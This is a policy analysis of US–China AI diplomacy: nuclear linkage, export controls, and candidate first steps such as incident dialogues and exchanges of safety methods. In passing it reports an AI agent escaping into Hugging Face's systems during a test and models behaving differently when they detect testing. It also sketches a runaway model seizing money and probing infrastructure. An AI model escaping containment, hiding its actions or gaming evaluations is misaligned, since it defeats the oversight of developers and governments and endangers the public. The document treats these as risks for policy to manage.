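Washington has not accepted a no-first-use policy. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon rejected the policy as too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. American allies in Asia and Europe rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first to defend them.

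American officials could easily run into this dispute if they tried to take the pledge further. If they asked which parts of China's missile warning use AI, for example, Chinese diplomats could reply that a promise not to strike first would do more for safety than a description of software. The white paper already outlines this reply by calling China's peaceful intentions and no-first-use policy the "most practical measure of transparency". China also has a reason to withhold technical details. Its arsenal is smaller, so it relies more on keeping an attacker unsure whether a first strike would destroy that arsenal.

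The reply would have some merit, since a government that trusted its rival never to strike first would have more reason to doubt a false alarm. Ernst Haas, the scholar of European integration, later called linking subjects that affect each other substantive linkage. He contrasted it with tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated subjects to gain leverage.

### The talks China suspended in July 2024

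China has already made nuclear talks with the United States depend on another issue, US arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries held arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China would "hold off" discussing another round because the sales had continued. The ministry said that the responsibility "fully lies with the US" and that Washington had to respect China's core interests before talks could continue.

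Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that Washington had in the meantime announced four possible sales of military electronics, aircraft parts and drones, worth just over $1 billion in total, and that Congress had provided $2 billion in military financing. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller responded to China's decision the same day, saying it undermined strategic stability.

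The arms sales to Taiwan may have been a convenient reason for the suspension as well as a real one. Lin was answering a question about American officials' complaints in the preceding weeks that China was declining another round and had not responded substantively to their suggestions. If the consultations were already making no progress, the arms sales allowed Beijing to blame Washington for ending them. A week after the suspension, Sun told the treaty meeting that China would not accept offers of dialogue from countries that were "constantly taking negative actions that undermine China's core interests".

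These events test the fear that nuclear demands would spread to AI. Xi accepted the American sentence on human control in Lima, four months after the suspension, although Washington had met none of China's conditions and had approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion, in late October. If China had applied the same conditions to AI, it would have refused the sentence until Washington changed its policy on Taiwan or no first use. Neither president made his promise conditional on the other's or on anything else.

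China could evidently separate this one sentence from the rest of its nuclear dispute with the United States. That was an easy test, because the sentence required no change in China's forces and refusing it would have given Beijing little leverage. An American request for information about AI in China's warning systems would be a harder test, but neither government has publicly made such a request.

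At the United Nations, Russia refused to separate AI from the wider nuclear balance, which came closer to what the critics predict than China's actions did.

### After New START

The dispute over nuclear arms has hardened since Lima. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but Russia stopped implementing it in 2023. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty had expired on 5 February 2026. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) called this the end of "U.S. unilateral restraint". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin called the expiry "truly regrettable" and urged Washington to resume talks with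 Moscow.

The American government now insists that any new agreement must include China. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Rubio (2026) argues that a treaty between Washington and Moscow alone is obsolete. He writes that China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and is on pace to pass 1,000 by 2030. Lin answered the American demand on the day the treaty expired, saying that China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being.

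The United States and China are deadlocked because Washington will not accept new limits unless China does too, and China will not negotiate until Washington and Moscow have cut their forces. DiNanno made the deadlock worse by accusing China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In February 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* found no indication that Trump's team had proposed arms control or risk reduction talks to China since returning to office.

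AI talks would probably stall too if nuclear negotiators ran them. But in May 2026, three months after New START expired, Trump and Xi agreed to start AI talks, and their officials held the first session in September. The two governments can talk about AI while their nuclear diplomacy is at a standstill. This answers part of the objection, but the talks went through trade officials, and public accounts do not mention nuclear weapons. The talks may have gone ahead because they left that subject out. If so, the critics are right about the danger, and the two governments avoided it by not building on the pledge.

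### Chips as the price of cooperation

In AI talks from Geneva onward, China has sought relief from American export controls. AsiaOne reports that China also argues AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling".

Moving AI into arms control would not keep chips out of the discussion. China's Department of Arms Control deals with both AI and export control, and the white paper covers both. Mokry reads the white paper as a sign that Beijing will resist any cap on its nuclear forces while trying to shape the rules for new technologies. AI talks run by arms control officials could therefore face China's demands on both chips and no first use.

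Trade officials are less likely to raise no first use, but they have more opportunity to bargain over chips. Bessent and He negotiate tariffs, rare earths and AI in the same rounds, so either could easily propose a swap. So far the American side seems to have kept chips separate. Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris* reports that Bessent told CNBC, after meeting He ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, that they had not discussed semiconductor controls. China's three-sentence account of the September AI session does not mention chips either, though Xi asked for looser controls at the summit that week.

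By Bessent's account, Xi did not refuse to discuss AI in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. This suggests that China had not made AI cooperation strictly conditional on chips. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times in July expected Washington to tighten its controls while it prepared for the talks, and thought that this would push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If the Chinese government also expected new restrictions, it had less reason to walk out when they came.

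MacCarthy and Schonander want the separation to be deliberate. In their Brookings commentary, they advise the two governments to keep export controls off the agenda and to avoid bargains such as better chips for China in return for limits on its openly released models. They want specialists to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each side adopts a safeguard because it finds the safeguard useful, whether or not the other does the same.

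They apply this restraint to Washington too. Most Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and American pressure against this would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety. They would also leave out Chinese access to the best American models, which the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in the United States.

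Some people who want much tighter export controls, including former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, think the talks should cover AI safety and leave out chips. But McGuire also hopes for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities.

The Brookings advice suits an exchange of testing methods, which both governments may want anyway. It suits McGuire's goal less well, because he is asking China to restrain its developers while American controls already hold them back, and China would probably want something in return. In the invented payoffs above, such an agreement leaves China with −1 and nothing to offset it. China might accept if it came to believe the limits were necessary for its own safety, and the alarm over Mythos may have moved it slightly in that direction. Otherwise, refusing to discuss chips protects the small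 agreements but gives up the large ones.

Whether AI talks come to resemble arms control depends more on what the governments ask of each other than on whether the talks began with nuclear weapons. Two governments that want mutual limits on powerful models will have to argue about fairness, cheating and compensation even if they never discuss nuclear weapons.

### How AI differs from nuclear arms

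Sullivan sees the Lima statement as a foundation for wider talks, but he doubts that those talks can copy nuclear arms control and gives five reasons why AI needs a different approach. He still thinks the comparison has some merit, because the superpowers managed a dangerous technology even at the height of the Cold War.

The first is verification. Outsiders can detect missiles and warheads by their signatures, but algorithms are hard to count, and it is even harder to discover everything one can do. New START had data exchanges and on-site inspections, and even DiNanno, a critic of the treaty, credits them with some useful verification. The human-control pledge has nothing comparable, so it gives negotiators no practice in checking AI systems. More basically, Jiang warns that Washington and Beijing could use identical words to justify different levels of autonomy, so he wants them to define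 "meaningful human control" together. Without a shared definition, inspectors can't check whether either side is keeping the pledge.

Sullivan's second reason is dual use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and military purposes. He sees a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, a line that the International Atomic Energy Agency has long policed. But an AI model that speeds up research and economic growth may also help someone kill.

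The ban on chemical weapons may be a closer precedent, because its inspectors also visit factories that make ordinary products. China had received 701 inspections under that treaty by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office. So Beijing has accepted foreign inspectors in its civilian industry when a treaty required it. But AI models may be harder to inspect than chemicals, which can be tested in a laboratory, because a model's dangerous abilities may appear only when someone finds the right way to ask for them.

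Third, arms control has mainly dealt with states that threaten each other. AI adds threats from terrorists, criminals and systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Sullivan sees both challenges and opportunities in this. One opportunity is that neither government has to weaken its own forces to protect itself from hackers, so the two have less to bargain over. This helps explain why Bessent's agenda in 2026 centered on nonstate actors and runaway agents.

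Fourth, competing private companies develop AI in the United States, so Sullivan wants a wider range of people involved in the talks. Unlike the pledge, an agreement on testing frontier models would depend on engineers at those companies. The government can restrict a company quickly, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June, but that order was a ban on access, which is much simpler than a testing program. If defense officials ran AI talks in secret, they would exclude the people who would have to carry out any agreement.

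The last difference is uncertainty about how far AI will advance. Nuclear negotiators knew roughly what to expect from a new weapon, such as a bigger explosion or a faster missile. Experts on AI disagree about whether it is a normal technology that societies will take decades to adopt or whether superintelligence is a few years away, which makes concessions very hard to value. A government that expects slow progress may see limits on powerful models as pointless, while one that expects superintelligence may consider them essential or, if it thinks it is winning, unacceptable. The negotiators themselves would then not know the payoffs in the table.

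In its analysis of the Woodside summit, Lawfare suggested hostile cyber operations as a different precedent. States have reached few large agreements on those operations, and it expected rules for military and intelligence uses of AI to develop the same way. Unless a crisis forced broader agreement, it thought small groups of countries and individual governments would do more than treaties.

Sullivan concludes that these difficulties are a reason for governments to start sooner. The export controls, testing rules and verification methods of the nuclear age took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain. He thinks AI diplomacy is in the early stages of an equally ambitious effort.

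## Would another first step work better?

Even if Sullivan is right that governments should start soon, a pledge that helps only slightly may be a worse first step than something else, because presidents and negotiators have little time for AI. In 2025 and 2026, American and Chinese analysts proposed five main starting points: extending the nuclear pledge, stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, exchanging safety methods, holding a standing dialogue on incidents, and dealing with loss of control.

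The two governments will take a first step only if each wants it for its own reasons. But neither learns much about the other from a step that any government would want. The Lima statement had this weakness, and so do some of the alternatives.

### Extending the nuclear pledge

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September 2026 summit, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang proposed ways to build on the pledge. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack could not tell an accident from a deliberate act.

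Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. For example, he fears that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

Sisson's rule would still allow a cyberattack on China's nuclear command network if a person ordered it. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, would go further. In a reply to Sisson's earlier essay, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he suggested that the two countries add a pledge to the Lima statement not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. He also proposed that a human should authorize any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane.

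China would probably gain more than the United States from Kahl's pledge on nuclear command, control and communications, because an attack that disabled its command network could leave its smaller arsenal useless. Beijing would therefore learn more from American agreement than Washington would from Chinese agreement. That could be valuable, since China learned almost nothing in Lima about American intentions.

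But these promises would be as hard to check as the Lima statement. A government might detect an intruder in its network without knowing whether a person had sent it.

Agreeing on a definition would also take time. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang himself calls for more research on actual military applications to establish what meaningful control means in practice.

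The American and Chinese governments might find it easier to each write their own definition of "human control" than to agree on one. The American and Chinese experts in the unofficial dialogue behind these proposals decided to build parallel glossaries of AI terms so that each team could see exactly what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The differences between the governments' definitions would be informative even if they never agreed on a shared one.

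Before the Beijing summit, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that Trump first reaffirm human control and then move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts (CNAS, 2026). That would provide the regular meetings that the Lima statement lacks. However, an earlier unofficial dialogue, in which the Carnegie Endowment and a partner institution published a joint report on the stability of nuclear command systems under cyberattack, did not influence the two governments. Jiang (2026) finds that the concerns it raised had no effect on their policy, and adds that mutual trust in cybersecurity is very low.

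### Stopping misuse by criminals and terrorists

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks preventing misuse by nonstate actors is perhaps the most promising place to begin. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao suggests focusing first on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Chinese and US governments could agree on categories of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their systems for labeling AI-generated content compatible and cooperate against fraud.

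People with experience of US–China talks rate nuclear risk fairly well as a topic. Kimmel combined ratings of feasibility and value from the seven former officials in his survey and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. The four highest-rated topics were nuclear risk and three concerning misuse: AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and nonstate actors. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software were more likely than not to be feasible.

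Agreement on stopping hackers would reveal little about either government's intentions, because even a government that planned to exploit its rival would want to keep hackers out of its own banks. China's policy on the models its companies release for anyone to download would reveal more, because criminals can strip out those models' safeguards. China could easily promise to fight misuse without restricting these models, but limiting the release of the most dangerous ones would require it to give up part of its industrial strategy.

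MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using safety talks to press China on open models. In their Brookings commentary, they suggest that the two sides could study how to secure such models, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Open models can also help in an emergency. Xiao says that when an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

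Governments use hackers too, so a list of forbidden cyber activities would soon raise questions about their own hacking. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal commercial secrets with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel blames the promise's failure partly on the word "intent", because neither side trusted the other to judge it. The two countries still distrust each other. Lawder and Chiacu report that on the day Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, he called an American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

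### Safety work in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend parallel action, in which each government acts whatever the other side does, rather than a reciprocal agreement, in which each acts because the other has promised to act too. The idea of parallel action comes from Sheehan (2026), who treats binding agreements as a bonus in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country.

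MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists start with three AI risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would postpone red lines or limits on release until the two sides had regained some trust.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, gave the example of models that may behave differently when they recognize they are being tested. Laboratories in both countries have to solve this problem for their tests to be reliable. China could also share its experience of regulation, since it already requires companies to register and test models.

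Some exchanges could help the rival build a stronger or more dangerous model. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. Singer would let the two sides compare how they organize red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

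Sheehan thinks the exchange would build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, but not in its intentions. A Chinese official can easily say that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but would find it harder to bluff through a detailed conversation about how to test for it. If Americans came away convinced that China understood the danger to itself, they could predict its behavior better than they could from a one-sentence pledge.

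The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the skeptical case. Its title recommends "targeted dialogue" with "maximum pressure", and it describes China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor. That record is a weaker objection to parallel action than to a treaty, because exchanging methods involves no commitment that China could break. But China could still collect American methods and offer little in return. Sheehan recommends walking away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips.

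Parallel action is also limited, as its supporters acknowledge, because each government does only what it would choose to do anyway. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, this makes it shallow. As a rough illustration, suppose two governments each have an 80 percent chance of adopting a certain safety test on their own. If they act separately, there will be 1.6 adoptions on average. Under a strict deal, both adopt the test if both accept, and neither does if either refuses. If they decide independently, the deal leads to more adoptions on average only if each is more than about 89 percent likely to accept, because 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80.

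Now suppose the safeguard is a pause in training powerful models, and each government has only a 1 percent chance of pausing on its own. A deal makes a pause by each government more likely if each is more than 10 percent likely to accept it, because both must accept and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Judging by these invented numbers, insisting on a deal could delay useful tests, but a pause will probably need one if pausing alone would let a rival pull ahead. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

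The United States and China could act in parallel without meeting. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the findings to make their own models safer.

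### A standing dialogue on incidents

Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent US–China dialogue on AI risks and incidents, adapted from the two countries' maritime talks. It would have four functions:

- Officials would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.
- They would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
- They would agree on procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
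- They would review incidents together afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world. This arrangement deals with what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI but governments make the decisions in a crisis.

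An article in Lawfare explains why both sides might want a line for such incidents. In one scenario, a civilian laboratory in a third country trains a powerful model that starts amassing money on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China learns of this first and may have only minutes to work with the United States to stop it. Neither government is to blame, so neither has to admit a mistake before calling the other.

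Reporting domestic incidents would be a better test of intentions. If a Chinese company's model broke into a foreign network and Beijing reported it before anyone else noticed, American officials would learn a great deal, because a government that wanted to deceive them would keep quiet. The Center for American Progress suggested that Washington start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese. The briefing would be more credible than another statement of principle because it would be embarrassing, though the attack was already public.

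The two governments could start without sharing secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", in which they first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Xiao would start by designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let this arrangement develop into a more formal crisis mechanism.

The main advantage of regular reporting over the pledge is repetition. A government can deceive its rival in one meeting, but it is harder to keep a false story consistent through years of reports that the other side can compare with its own intelligence. The main weakness is that a serious AI incident might come during a political crisis, and Chinese officials have often left calls unanswered during past crises.

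### Loss of control as common ground

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry. In April 2026, three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that it was a shared danger. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) conclude in *Ahead of Beijing* that the United States and China have a basis for a structured dialogue that would serve both.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has adapted an intelligence method called indications and warning to AI. Analysts use the method to list the signs that would come before an attack, such as unusual troop movements, and then watch for them. For AI, the signs might include a model that hides its actions from its developers. A shared list would take little work to draw up and would give participants in a standing dialogue something definite to report.

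Their evidence for Chinese interest consists of conversations with people who chose to meet them. Singer offers firmer evidence. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said that its results were similar to his company's. The Center for American Progress points out that Beijing also has a selfish reason to care, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party may fear an American laboratory that rushes out a dangerous model more than it fears its own companies.

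Governments give up almost nothing by talking about loss of control, so agreeing that it would be bad reveals about as much about their intentions as the nuclear pledge did. Slowing AI development to prevent it would reveal far more, because a government determined to win the race would refuse. The Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development, and to set up a working group on how to slow it.

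Each government has called the other the obstacle. Chinese state television insisted that any rules apply to American companies first and that officials separate real threats from technological competition. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a security dilemma, and better information about intentions would be more useful here than on any other subject. But the stakes are also the highest, and in Kydd's model even a well-meaning government won't take a large risk as its first step when trust is low.

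### The starting points compared

The entries in the table are judgments based on the evidence above. The Lima statement appears first for comparison.

| Starting point | Cost | Can the other side check? | Information about intentions | Needs the pledge first? | Progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement | Very low | Hardly | Very little | – | Made in 2024 |
| Shared definition of human control | Low to moderate | Only the text | Some, from differences in definitions | Yes | None announced |
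| Limits on AI attacks against NC3 | Moderate | Poorly | Some, mainly for China | No, but it would help | None announced, though the Shenzhen understanding covers major military actions |
| Stopping misuse by nonstate actors | Low, unless it limits open models | Partly | Little at first | No | On the agenda, no published protocol |
| Parallel exchange of testing methods | Low | Partly, through technical discussion | Little about intentions, more about competence | No | Bessent expected it in November, no confirmation |
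| Standing incident dialogue | Low at first, higher when reporting failures | Partly, by comparing reports with other evidence | Little at first, a lot over time | No | Dialogue and incident channel agreed, no published rules |
| Talks on loss of control | Low | Partly | Little | No | General wording on human control |
| Limits to prevent loss of control | Very high | Poorly at present | A great deal | No | None |

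By December 2026 the standing dialogue had made the most progress. Lonergan notes that the planned dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of AI power between them. That makes them easy to accept, but it also makes the agreement weak evidence of either government's intentions. Officials will learn more from how the two sides use the channel.

### Which steps need the pledge first

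Only a shared definition of human control over nuclear use clearly builds on the Lima statement, because officials would be defining a promise they had already made. Kahl's pledge on NC3 could stand alone, since a government can promise not to attack a rival's command network with AI without saying anything about its own launch decisions. The Lima statement might still make that pledge easier for Chinese officials to discuss. CNAS made a similar assumption when it wanted Trump to begin by reaffirming the statement.

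Governments can compare tests, report incidents or fight hackers without first making a pledge about nuclear weapons. China also seems to have been willing to discuss AI without reference to the pledge. According to CNAS, it raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, though the leaders did not discuss it in depth. Xiao once called the Lima statement a "valuable precedent" that showed the two countries could agree on existential issues despite their security concerns, but her September 2026 plan for the renewed dialogue does not mention the statement.

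MacCarthy and Schonander see the statement as a model of parallel action. That is a reason to copy its form in other areas, but officials could do so without first widening the pledge.

### Pursuing several at once

Most of these steps take few resources and don't depend on one another, so governments could try several at once. If one failed, another might survive, though this is less likely if they would fail for the same reasons.

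Suppose the two governments take five steps, and each has a 30 percent chance of lasting two years. If the steps last or fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance of a political crisis that ends all five, and that without a crisis each has an independent 60 percent chance of lasting. Each step still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one lasts is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49 percent.

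The second case better matches what has happened. Kimmel recalls that after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change together. Five official working groups would therefore offer less protection than they appear to. Steps that can continue without Beijing's or Washington's permission, such as publishing safety research, would add more protection.

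Both governments are also short of people who understand frontier AI. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects. With more subjects, either side could more easily hold up one to gain something on another. Exchanging test methods and reporting incidents would suit a single group because they need the same specialists, and misuse could supply many of the first cases for both. Talks on NC3 need military officers and secrecy, so they fit better in the defense channels. The specialists could then keep meeting if the nuclear talks stalled.
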